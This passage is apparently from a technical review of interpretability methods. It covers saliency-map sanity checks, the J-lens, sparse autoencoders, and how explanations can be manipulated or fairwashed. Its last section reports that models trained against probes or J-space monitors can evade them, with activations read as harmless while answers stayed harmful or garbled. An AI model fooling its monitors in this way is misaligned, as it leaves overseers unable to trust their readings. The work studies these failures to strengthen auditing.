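However, even ordinary gradients can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with a single random filter, a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern changes at edges and stays constant in uniform areas, so edges appear in the map without any training. A network's architecture can therefore contribute structure that a user might mistake for something learned.

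### Criticisms of the test

Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that integrated gradients did poorly because the comparison ignored signs, and that the method passes when the comparison includes them. Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations are consistent with this. The poor results still matter to anyone who looks only at absolute values, as many published maps lead people to do.

In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld questioned the choice of tasks. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, nearly every informative pixel belongs to the digit. Two very different networks may therefore both depend on those pixels, and their maps can be similar because of the task, not because the method ignores the weights. Yona and Greenfeld designed simple tasks to test this, and some of the original conclusions did appear to depend on the task.

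*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that noisy maps score well on the test. It proved that, if the two maps aren't negatively correlated, their expected SSIM is lowest when they are uncorrelated. A method that ignores the network and returns fresh random numbers therefore gets the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage on the test.

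They also compared the methods on another test, which blurs the highest-scoring patches of an image and measures how much the network's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation, one of the worst methods under randomization, clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This test isn't perfect either, since partly blurred photos are unlike those the network was trained on, but it does measure the trained network's behavior.

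Another criticism is that the tests randomize the top layers first, which initially leaves the lower layers working as before. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no network built on top of them can respond to it, and a correct map will score the grass at zero both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose random weights combine two equally sized groups of activations, one ten times as strong as the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution is at least as large only about 3 percent of the time.

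Skip connections preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomized one of the last layers of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, and found that the network's outputs still correlated strongly with the original ones. They then split an explanation into two parts. The part that passes through the skip connection hardly changed, while the part that passes through the random weights changed a great deal but was smaller. Since the network's output changed little, a faithful explanation should have changed little too.

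They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a method at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of their versions averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which removes some of the advantage the test gives noisy maps. This made gradient maps look less sensitive to the weights, but reduced the largest difference between methods only slightly, from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a network with skip connections.

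Their other version randomizes the whole network and measures how much the map's complexity increases. It ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, the reverse of the original result. It also ranked random scores lower than the original test did, though in some settings they still ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

In these experiments, every method's maps changed at least somewhat, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version of the test. This is a weak defense of guided backpropagation, because a map that changes only a little when a network loses everything it has learned is of little use for finding out what the network learned. The criticisms are a good reason to distrust rankings based on the test, but none of them is an objection to the requirement that an explanation depend on the weights.

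### The residual path in a J-lens score

Neither of the original causes applies unchanged to the J-lens. Its backward pass uses the true derivative, which keeps both positive and negative values, so it doesn't collapse in the way Sixt and colleagues described. The R-lens freezes or rescales quantities in the backward pass but doesn't discard negative ones. The J-lens does multiply by the activation, but it sums the products over all dimensions, as saliency scores for text do.

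The J-lens has another possible source of insensitivity, which resembles the skip connections in ResNet. Before the final normalization, the score of token w is

s_w = u_w · (J h)

where h is the activation, J is the averaged Jacobian and u_w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. All three come from training. The layers up to the one under study produce h, the layers after it determine J, and the unembedding matrix supplies u_w.

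Each later layer adds something to the residual stream, so the final vector at a position is

h_final = h + b₁ + b₂ + … + b_n

where b_k is what the kth later layer adds. The derivative of h_final with respect to h is the identity matrix I plus the derivatives of the b terms. At later positions there is no direct copy of h, and only attention carries its influence there. Adding up all these effects and averaging over positions and texts gives, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the ranking,

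J = I + N

where N contains everything that passes through the later layers. The score is then

s_w = u_w · h + u_w · (N h)

The first term is the logit lens score. Replacing the later layers' weights with random ones removes N's learned structure but leaves the first term unchanged.

The readout can therefore remain close to the logit lens, depending on the ratio ρ of the length of N h to the length of h. If N h points in a random direction and the unembedding vectors are spread fairly evenly, the correlation between the random-layer scores and the logit lens scores is about 1/√(1 + ρ²). This is 0.96 for ρ = 0.3, 0.71 for ρ = 1 and 0.32 for ρ = 3.

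The ratio depends on the scale of the random weights. Normalization gives each layer an input of roughly fixed length, so a random layer adds about the same amount to a short activation as to a long one. Trained activations that are long compared with what the random layers add will pass through almost unchanged. A tester could therefore make the J-lens look insensitive by choosing small random weights, or sensitive by choosing large ones. Shuffling the entries of each trained weight matrix is better, because it destroys the learned structure but keeps the overall size of the entries.

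Staying close to the logit lens is not the same as staying close to the trained J-lens. Suppose that the activation is (3, 1) and that two tokens, A and B, have the unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The logit lens gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. If the trained Jacobian swaps the two coordinates, the J-lens gives 1 and 3, so B ranks first. Now let random later layers produce

N = [0.1 −0.2; 0.2 0.1]

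The scores become 3.1 and 1.7, and A ranks first again. Here the randomization turns the J-lens list back into the logit lens list.

The list will stay the same only where the two trained lenses agree. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they agree closely in the last several layers and diverge earlier. A randomization test will therefore tend to show little change near the output but should show much more in the middle layers, where auditors mostly use the lens.

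The lens can be correct even if its list stays the same after the later layers are randomized. If an activation points toward the unembedding vector for "spider", the residual path carries it to the output whether those layers are trained or random. Both models become more likely to output "spider", as the lens predicts. The lens fails only if its list stays the same while the activation's effect on the output changes. A tester can check this by adding the same lens vector to both models and comparing how much the token's logit rises.

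The same distinction applies to attribution patching. A component with the same activation on both prompts scores zero whatever the weights are, which is correct because patching it would change nothing. The detached Jacobian also includes the residual path, so the same caution applies to its matrices.

### Jacobians of untrained models

Two studies have measured how much of the J-lens remains when a model's layers are random. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) examined whether different models arrange their lens vectors in similar ways. For each of 23 language models, they calculated the cosine between every pair of lens vectors for 1,456 common words. They then compared the resulting tables of cosines across model families, using a measure that is 1 for proportional tables and about 0 for unrelated ones.

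| What lies between the activation and the unembedding | Agreement between models |
|---|---|
| Trained layers | 0.78 |
| Nothing (the unembedding vectors themselves) | 0.64 |
| Random layers | 0.57 |

The random-layer result comes from ten of the models, which kept their trained unembedding matrices. Nearly three quarters of the agreement remained after the layers were randomized. The unembedding vectors alone score 0.64, so the remaining agreement came from the trained unembedding, and the random layers contributed nothing. Someone applying the 2018 test mechanically might overlook this and reject the J-lens.

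The contribution of the trained layers is much clearer when the comparison is weighted to account for how the activations vary. With this weighting, agreement was 0.91 for the trained Jacobians. It fell to 0.58 when Murphy and Brostow kept the same activations but replaced the Jacobians with the identity matrix, and to 0.54 when they used the Jacobians of random layers instead. Randomizing the layers of image classifiers also made steering with lens vectors about 3.5 times weaker.

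The other study, *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, is an independent developer's set of lenses for 24 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with published intermediate versions. The developer took 32 random directions v in the final residual stream and used the averaged Jacobian J to find the matching directions at layer 20, Jᵀv. An untrained model's directions had an average cosine of 0.509 with those of the fully trained model, so the two sets look fairly similar.

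The similarity came almost entirely from the residual path. Since J = I + N, the result for each direction is v + Nᵀv, and both models share the v term. Subtracting v from both results reduced their cosine to 0.008. The shared v can make the results similar even when the Nᵀv terms are unrelated. For example, if v and the two models' Nᵀv terms all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, each sum has length √2 and the cosine between the sums is 0.5.

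After the subtraction, similarity to the final model also rose steadily during training. Two lenses fitted to the same checkpoint on separate sets of 25 documents had a cosine of 0.987, so differences in cosine smaller than 0.013 are not meaningful.

Four incorrect versions of the developer's code produced plausible numbers and sensible patterns for individual tokens. One recorded the activations entering each layer instead of those leaving it, and its output still matched a published lens with a cosine of 0.96. Only the comparison with that lens revealed the errors. A list that looks reasonable is therefore weak evidence that the calculation was correct, and a high cosine means little unless we know what cosine a wrong or untrained version would get.

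Both studies suggest that the averaged Jacobian depends heavily on what the later layers have learned, once one accounts for the residual path. They don't show how much this matters to an auditor, who reads a list of tokens for a particular activation. Murphy and Brostow compared the geometry of whole sets of lens vectors, and the Olmo developer compared random directions. No published test appears to compare J-lens token lists for the same activations before and after randomization.

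### Readable features without learned structure

A sparse autoencoder may find readable features even in a transformer that was never trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of transformers with random weights. They used an automated procedure to score how well short descriptions captured the features. These scores and the usual measures of autoencoder quality were similar for random and trained transformers, across several model sizes and layers.

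A random transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input text. A feature that responds to words about the weather may reflect a pattern in the text that survived a random transformation, much as the outline of the bird survived in the saliency maps. Such a feature does describe the activations, but a high interpretability score isn't evidence that the model learned the concept or uses it.

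Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a trained language model, and compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

- The *frozen decoder* has random feature directions that never change, so training can adjust only when each feature is active.
- The *frozen encoder* has random weights for deciding when a feature is active, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.
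- The *soft-frozen decoder* may adjust its random directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. It scored 0.69 against their 0.72 on a test of whether single features can identify concepts such as sentiment. On a test of causal editing, such as changing the country a model associates with Paris but not the language, it scored 0.73 against their 0.72.

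The soft-frozen directions are less random than their name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36 percent of its squared length in new directions, which allows a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to where it began. Random vectors in a space of over 2,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a soft-frozen vector can still learn a great deal. The completely frozen versions scored lower on causal editing, at about 0.6, and reconstructed the activations much less accurately. Still, they did far better than we would expect if these tests measured only learned features.

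Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

These results affect derivative measures that use an autoencoder's features. OpenAI's latent attribution uses a true gradient, so its scores depend on the model's weights. But the name an auditor gives to a high-scoring feature is not guaranteed to depend on them, so steering with the feature is an important check on the name. Attribution graphs use transcoders, which Korznikov and colleagues did not test.

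The J-lens has an even more basic version of this problem. It always returns words, because every row of the unembedding matrix corresponds to a token. With a random Jacobian, it would still produce a ranked list of real words, and a reader who expects deception may find a few that fit.

### A method that passed

*Distributed alignment search* tests whether a model uses a particular variable, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. It trains a rotation of activation space so that one block of coordinates holds the variable. To check the result, the researcher copies this block from one input's activation into another's and sees whether the model's answer changes as it should if the block holds the variable. The researcher therefore uses gradients to find the rotation but evaluates it by the effect of real interventions.

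A flexible enough rotation might succeed by chance. In the original tests of the method on a small random network, enlarging the network's internal layer raised accuracy to as high as 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* ran the missing check on the original work's main example, a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another. The best of three runs on the trained model had an accuracy of 0.952, compared with at most 0.393 for a fully random model.

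The post also reports a test that randomized the model from the top down. Randomizing only the final classifier left the accuracy at 0.947, because the search could still find the variables in the layers below. Randomizing the top layer as well reduced it to 0.68, and continuing down to the layer under study reduced it to 0.55. A method that depends on both the activation and the layers that use it should degrade in this way.

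The random networks may have made the test too easy, though. Once the top layer was random, the model scored the same on its own task as a model that always gives the same answer. If a network's answers barely change with its input, an intervention can hardly produce the right ones.

Another check in the post avoids this problem by keeping the trained model and randomizing the hypothesis. Accuracy was 0.503 when the variables were random labels unrelated to the sentences, and 0.507 when the expected answers were shuffled. The search could not fit an arbitrary hypothesis to a working model. The post tested only obviously wrong hypotheses, and plausible but false ones would be a harder test. TCAV's random concepts also keep the model, but randomize the direction.

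### Randomizing the three parts of the J-lens separately

A J-lens score combines three learned parts, so randomizing the whole model at once would not show which part caused a change in the list. Randomizing one part and keeping the other two as trained is more informative.

| Part to randomize | How | What the test can show | When an unchanged list is legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation h | Randomize the layers up to the one under study, but keep the trained J | Whether the list depends on what the model worked out from the prompt | For words in the prompt, which the residual path can carry upward |
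| The averaged Jacobian J | Randomize the later layers and fit J again, but keep the trained h | Whether the lens adds anything to the logit lens | Where the trained J-lens and the logit lens already agree |
| The unembedding matrix | Shuffle which word belongs to which row | Whether readers find meaning in arbitrary lists | Never |

The prompts should have known intermediate steps, such as "spider" in the question about the animal that spins webs. The tester records the rank of the intermediate concept and the number of top 25 tokens that two lists share.

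If the lower layers are randomized, "spider" should disappear because the model can no longer infer it, though "webs" and "legs" may remain. The test must keep the trained J, since fitting a new one to the randomized model would change two parts at once.

A test of the later layers should compare the lists from four lenses: the trained J-lens, the logit lens, the J-lens with random later layers, and a lens with an entirely random matrix and no residual path. The last is the noise control that Binder and colleagues found missing from the original test. It will change the list the most, so the size of the change can't be used to measure quality. If "spider" ranks high with the trained J-lens and low with the other three, the trained later layers are responsible for the reading. If it ranks equally high with the logit lens and with random later layers, the activation already contained the word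 in a directly readable form, and the averaged Jacobian added nothing.

The test needs several sets of random weights, because one set may happen to favor a word. The tester should also run the partly random model and measure how adding the lens vector for "spider" affects its output. This measurement distinguishes a lens that correctly describes a similar effect from one that has missed a change.

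Shuffling the words tests the reader, an auditor or AI agent who receives a mixture of genuine and shuffled lists and says what each one suggests about the model. If shuffled lists lead to accusations of fraud or manipulation nearly as often as genuine ones, the genuine accusations are weak evidence. A fairer version swaps words only with others of similar frequency, so that strange tokens don't reveal which lists were shuffled.

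Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the list of words can look relevant even when the whole model is random. The residual path carries the current token's embedding to the output, where its dot product with itself is much larger than with other random vectors. If the random layers don't add too much, that token will rank first. This is the closest equivalent in text to the outline of the bird. To avoid this, the tester should check whether the list contains any word that isn't in the prompt, and randomize the output copy of the matrix separately.

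A label randomization test would require training a second language model on text with its words in random order, which is practical only for small models. A substitute that takes less compute is to use checkpoints from a single model's training. The tester can find the checkpoint at which the model first answers two-step questions correctly and check whether the intermediate concepts enter the lists at about the same time. If they appear long before the model can use them, the lists may reflect simple word associations, such as "webs" with "spider".

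## Manipulability: changing the derivative without changing the behavior

A randomization test destroys a model's behavior and checks whether the explanation changes. The opposite test preserves the behavior and checks whether the explanation changes anyway. Many saliency maps fail this test too. Since 2017, researchers have substantially changed these maps by altering an image too slightly for anyone to notice, or by altering a network in ways that hardly affect its answers.

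This is possible partly because outputs on real data leave some slopes undetermined, as in the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal. A sharply curved function can also have very different slopes at two neighboring points with the same output.

### Altered images

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photos that a network classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. They made the changes in up to 300 steps, each moving the image in the direction that most altered its saliency map, and kept only images that still got the original label. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's center of mass, and a third shifted the map toward a chosen region. In a photo of a trailer truck, the third version moved the highlighted area to a cloud above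 the truck.

The attacks worked on plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, though integrated gradients were the hardest to alter. Even after random changes of plus or minus 8, the new maps shared on average less than 30 percent of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels with the originals. An auditor could therefore get a different map from noise in the image, without any adversary.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain this with the matrix H of second derivatives. If the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ. For a linear model H is zero, so the map can't change. For a model g(w·x), which applies one curved function g to a weighted sum, the relative change in every entry of the gradient is

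(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

An attacker who can change each input by up to ε can make w·δ as large as ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and d equal entries, this is ε√d, which is 10ε for 100 inputs and about 390ε for the 150,000 values in a typical photo. Small changes to an image can alter a network's answer for the same reason: many tiny changes add up. In this simple model, the same δ changes both the answer and the gradient. In deeper networks, the direction that changes the gradient can differ from the one that changes the answer, so an attacker can change the saliency map without changing the answer.

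Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the entire map. They picked pairs of images at random, used the saliency map of one as a target h_t, and altered the other image to minimize

‖h(x_new) − h_t‖² + γ‖g(x_new) − g(x)‖²

where h is the map, g is the network's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. After a few thousand steps, a photo of a dog had the map of a cat. In another example, the map was a legible sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated. They tested six methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, on 100 images each. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

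Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. An attacker can move the input along this surface, which changes the gradient's direction but not the output. The direction changes faster where the surface is more curved. For example, let the output be the distance from the origin, √(x₁² + x₂²). At (0.01, 0) the output is 0.01 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0, 0.01) the output is still 0.01, but the gradient is (0, 1), so all the importance has moved from the first input to the second. They proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance traveled along the surface.

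One defense follows from the proof. A ReLU has a sharp bend, which makes the surface sharply curved. Replacing every ReLU with a rounded version, only while computing the map, lowers the limit on how far the map can change. This mostly restored the original maps of the altered images, and the maps remained harder to manipulate when the attacker knew about the defense. SmoothGrad protected the maps about as well but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes. Both defenses have the drawback that Mehrpanah and colleagues identified, since the map then describes a smoother network than the one in use. The alternative is to smooth the network itself. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained a classifier of handwritten digits on images altered to disturb its maps. The maps became much more stable, and accuracy hardly changed.

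Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the network, because the gradient correctly describes the network at both the original and the altered image. An auditor errs by treating the slope at one point as an explanation for a whole neighborhood.

Pointwise derivatives in activation space have the same weakness, because language models are curved there too, as the work on steering showed. Text makes the attack harder because an attacker can't change a word by a thousandth. Averaging attribution patching over many prompts also makes it harder, because the attacker would have to distort the results on many of them. The J-lens largely avoids the problem because its matrix J is the same for every prompt. If an activation changes by Δh, a token's score before normalization changes by v_w·Δh, which is small when Δh is small. A change in the text can still alter the list of tokens, but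 only by altering the activation.

### Altered networks

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) changed the network instead. They imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. The developer leaves the bias in place but retrains the model so that its explanations no longer show it, and a regulator who sees only the new model finds nothing wrong.

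Heo and colleagues retrained three standard photo classifiers to minimize the usual classification error plus a term for the saliency map. In one version, the map had to highlight the frame of every image. In others, the pixels that used to score highest had to score low, or the map's center had to move. The table gives the share of 10,000 new images on which each attack on Grad-CAM succeeded, judged by thresholds they chose.

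| Attack on Grad-CAM | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | 89% | 97% | 82% |
| Hide the most important pixels | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Move the center of the map | 81% | 67% | 73% |

The attacks all reduced accuracy by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. A harder attack was designed to swap the elephant's map with the fire truck's map in a picture containing both. It succeeded about 95 percent of the time on VGG19 with one method, but almost never on DenseNet121.

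The new maps would be correct if the retrained networks had really started to use the frame. To check, Heo and colleagues perturbed pixels in order of importance and measured how much confidence fell. Following the original map's order lowered confidence by nearly the same amount in the original and retrained networks, whereas following the new map's order lowered it less than a random order did. This showed that the retrained network still used the object and that the new map was wrong.

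Grad-CAM could be fooled even though it takes its derivative at an internal layer and had passed the randomization tests. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, and Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 points of top-five accuracy (how often the right answer is among the network's top five) to do it convincingly. An average over many points is harder to manipulate than a single slope, which is mildly encouraging for the J-lens, although the J-lens averages over different texts rather than noisy copies of one input.

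In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explained why such changes are possible and proved a bound on how closely the new gradient map can match a chosen target. Suppose that inputs have D coordinates, but real data lie on a d-dimensional surface, so they vary in only d independent ways. For any network and any target map, there is another network with identical outputs on the whole surface and a gradient map close to the target. With the scores suitably scaled, the mean squared difference between the gradient map and the target is at most d/D. If images with 3,072 pixel values vary in only 50 independent ways, this bound is about 0.016.

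Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants with 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient shows the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes, which always equal 0.4 × income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing anyone's score. The gradient for gender, income and taxes becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender seems irrelevant.

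In experiments on small images, retraining made the networks' saliency maps show the number 42. The maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target image, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single retrained network produced manipulated maps under plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

Their defense is to remove the part of the gradient that points away from the surface on which the data lie. In the loan example, this means subtracting the component along (0, 0.4, −1). Both the honest and the manipulated gradient then become (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender again has the largest component. For real images, the defense requires estimating the surface near each input. This took 48 hours on four graphics processors for one collection of small images, and Anders and colleagues considered it a challenge for large photos.

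The activations of a language model may also leave some directions unused, so the same freedom could exist there. Its effect depends on what a measure multiplies the slope by. Suppose that n·h equals a constant b for every real activation h at some layer. Someone could alter the later layers to add a(n·h − b) to the final residual stream, where a is any vector. The addition is zero on real text, but it adds a multiple of the matrix anᵀ to J. The lens score of token w therefore changes by a multiple of

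(u_w·a)(n·h) = (u_w·a)b

If b is zero, the lists stay the same, however much J changes. In the loan example, the gradient-times-input scores for income and taxes are huge, but their sum is still 0.1 × income, and the J-lens uses only sums of this kind. If b isn't zero, each token's score shifts by a fixed amount on every prompt, and the lists can change. Attribution patching is unaffected in both cases, because it multiplies the slope by the difference between two real activations, and n·h is the same for both.

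This protection is incomplete. If real activations lie on a curved surface, the unused direction varies across the surface, so the alteration can change different prompts' lists differently. The lens vectors also change even when the lists don't, which affects anyone who uses the vectors for steering.

### Adding one function to every logit

Some changes leave the outputs identical on every possible input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out one that follows from the softmax. If the same quantity t is added to every logit z_i, the probabilities don't change:

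e^(z_i + t) / Σ_j e^(z_j + t) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The factor e^t cancels even if t depends on the input, but the slope of each logit then changes by the slope of t.

If a model chooses between two tokens with logits z_A = 2h and z_B = h, where h is a single activation, adding t = −5h to both gives −3h and −4h. The difference between the logits is still h, so the model's predictions don't change, but the slope of A's logit goes from 2 to −3. An auditor who looks only at that slope would conclude that raising h makes A less likely, when it makes A more likely.

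Lerma and Lucas made this change to VGG19 in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), setting t to ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM applied to the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Grad-CAM applied to the probabilities gave the same map as before. Further training wouldn't remove the change, because the training error doesn't depend on t. They add in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) that two ordinary training runs could end with the same outputs but very different logit gradients, so the problem doesn't require an attacker.

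Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients look sensible when training constrains them so little. They suggest that the logits also capture, by accident, what typical images of each class look like. Gradient maps became clearer when they trained networks to capture this better, and deteriorated when they trained networks to capture it worse. A convincing map may therefore show more about what the class looks like than about how the network distinguishes it from other classes.

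In a transformer, the simplest way to add such a function is to add one vector c to every row of the unembedding matrix. (This requires a model with a separate embedding matrix.) Every logit then rises by c·n, where n is the normalized final vector. The J-lens uses the same matrix, so its score for each token becomes

(u_w + c)·norm(Jh) = u_w·norm(Jh) + c·norm(Jh)

The last term is the same for every token. J is unaffected because it describes the final residual stream, not the logits. The ranking and the lens's probabilities therefore do not change at all.

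Adding c changes each lens vector from v_w to v_w + Jᵀc. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses individual lens vectors, as well as the ranking, to check whether a concept's score, or its cosine with the activation, exceeds a threshold. It also breaks an activation into a small number of lens vectors. Adding c can change both results. A swap moves the activation along the difference between two lens vectors. Adding c doesn't change that difference, but it can change how far the activation moves.

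These uses also give different results. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared a concept's coefficient in such a decomposition with its rank in the lens readout. The correlation was only 0.24, and the coefficient was exactly zero in 91 percent of activations. The ranking's stability is therefore no reason to trust the decomposition.

Among the pointwise measures, TCAV is vulnerable to this manipulation because it uses the slope of a single class logit. If t has a steep negative slope along the stripes vector, the TCAV score for zebras can fall from 0.9 to 0 while every prediction stays the same. Attribution patching is safe when it uses a logit difference or a log-probability, as it usually does, and OpenAI's latent attribution is safe because it uses the loss. The logit difference is the best choice where a natural second answer exists, since it also avoids softmax saturation. Otherwise,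 an auditor can subtract the average logit from each logit, or the average row from the unembedding matrix, which removes t or c completely.

### Shifting the activations by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, studied a change to the other factor in a slope-times-activation score, the activation. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, subtracted 1 from every pixel, and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. If a unit in that layer computes w·x + b, and every image becomes x + m, the new constant is b − w·m. The unit's value and everything after it then stay the same.

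The plain gradient didn't change, but gradient times input did, because it multiplies the same gradient by different pixel values. Integrated gradients changed with a baseline of zero but not with a black image as the baseline, since the value for black shifts with the other pixels. When m was a checkerboard image instead of a single value, the checkerboard appeared in the maps with either baseline. SmoothGrad didn't help, because averaging a method over noisy copies of the input doesn't remove its dependence on m.

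The same calculation works for activations. Let every activation at a layer become h + m, and let the later layers begin by removing m. The slopes at corresponding points are the same, so J is too. The lens score of token w before normalization becomes

v_w·(h + m) = v_w·h + v_w·m

The extra term is the same on every prompt but varies by token, so it can change the ranking. For example, if tokens A and B score 3 and 1, and m adds 0 to A and 5 to B, then B outranks A, 6 to 3.

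TCAV isn't affected, because it uses only slopes. Attribution patching subtracts one activation from another and OpenAI's method subtracts the average activation, so m cancels in both. The logit lens has the same problem as the J-lens.

A real transformer allows such shifts only to a limited extent. Each layer divides its input by a measure of the input's size, and adding m changes that size by an amount that depends on h. Adjusting a layer's constants therefore can't remove m exactly, and many current models have no such constants. Where they exist, the adjustment works well if m is small. For example, if h has length 10 and m is perpendicular to it with length 1, adding m changes the length by only 0.5 percent. Removing m exactly would require two extra layers, one that adds m and one that subtracts it, and would distort only the readings taken between them. An auditor who inspected the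 architecture would notice two layers whose output never varies.

Older models such as GPT-2 do allow one exact shift. Their normalization first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, so adding the same number to every entry has no effect on any layer. The shift therefore reaches the end of the model only along the residual path, and the final normalization removes it there, so it doesn't affect the J-lens.

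Deliberate shifts are therefore a minor threat, but the component that all activations at a layer share has the same effect. This component is the average activation μ, which adds v_w·μ to token w's score on every prompt. Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, repeats a warning from He and colleagues that logit-lens scores mix the statistics of the corpus with the concepts in an activation. The term v_w·μ is one possible source of this mixing in both lenses. Suppose it is 4 for token A and 1 for token B, and the current activation's difference from the average adds 0 to A and 2 to B. A then scores 4 and B scores 3, so A ranks first even though only B is related to this prompt.

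*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* compares the J-lens with the best *affine* prediction of the final residual stream, which has a constant as well as a slope. If f̄ is the average final state, an affine version of the lens would use

f̄ + J(h − μ)

A shift by m moves both h and μ, so it cancels in h − μ. Leaving out f̄ gives J(h − μ), which shows only how the activation differs from the average. This centered score would be a sensible addition to any audit, but it could hide a concept that is always present. For example, the model organism that catered to its grader's biases had "reward" in its lists even for arithmetic questions, so subtracting that model's own average might remove much of the signal. An auditor could subtract a comparison model's average instead, but a shift between the two models would then affect the score.

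The scale of the activations is also partly arbitrary. *Gathered, Not Admitted* notes that for any positive numbers a_ℓ, some network computes the same function with the residual stream at layer ℓ multiplied by a_ℓ. (An ordinary transformer would need an extra multiplier on its skip connections.) This rescaling divides the lens matrix J by a_ℓ, apart from a factor for the final layer, so the product Jh keeps its direction and the ranking stays the same. But the size of J changes, so comparing it between layers is unsafe without correcting for the typical length of the activations.

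### Altered concept examples

An attacker can also change the direction that an auditor uses, without changing the model or the audited inputs. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge did this to TCAV by making small changes to the example images that define a concept, which changed the concept vector. The attack could make an irrelevant concept seem important to a class, or make an important one, such as stripes for zebras, seem irrelevant.

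Steering vectors and other directions learned from examples depend on their data in the same way. The main remedy is for auditors to choose their own examples and prevent the model's developer from altering them. The J-lens needs no concept examples, but it needs a corpus, which auditors should select with the same care.

### Training against a monitor

A language model might come to mislead a monitor without anyone intending it if the monitor's readings affect the model's training. Mosafer reports that J-space monitors can be evaded in small language models.

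Training against an internal monitor doesn't always make the monitor useless, though. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained three models against *probes*, small classifiers that detect a property such as harmfulness from a model's activations. Two of the models initially complied with harmful requests, and the third often lied under pressure. The training pushed each model to produce activations that the probes would classify as harmless or honest, while limiting how much its ordinary answers could change.

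The results depended on whether the researchers kept refitting the probes during training. With fixed probes, the activations soon crossed to the harmless side of the boundary, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell substantially. Honesty in the third model rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little loss of general ability.

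They then fitted new linear probes to the trained models and found that these could still read the information. The probes scored a random harmful example above a random harmless one at a rate of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, the rate was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

This is good news for monitoring, but the improvement in behavior was partly superficial. The models trained for harmlessness almost never refused openly, and often changed the subject or produced garbled text. The new probes were also tested on examples similar to those used to fit them. A probe learns from labeled activations, so the result doesn't show that a measure built from derivatives would still work after the same training.

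It does suggest that an auditor should refit a lens after further training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) instead fitted one lens to the original Qwen3-8B, using 24 short texts, and read every version of the model through it. It counted how many of the top ten tokens were words like "false" and "mistaken". Using a single lens makes the counts easier to compare, because any difference must come from the activations. But if training changes what the later layers do with a direction, the old lens will still map it to the old word. Reading each model with both the original lens and a refitted one would show whether this affects the counts.

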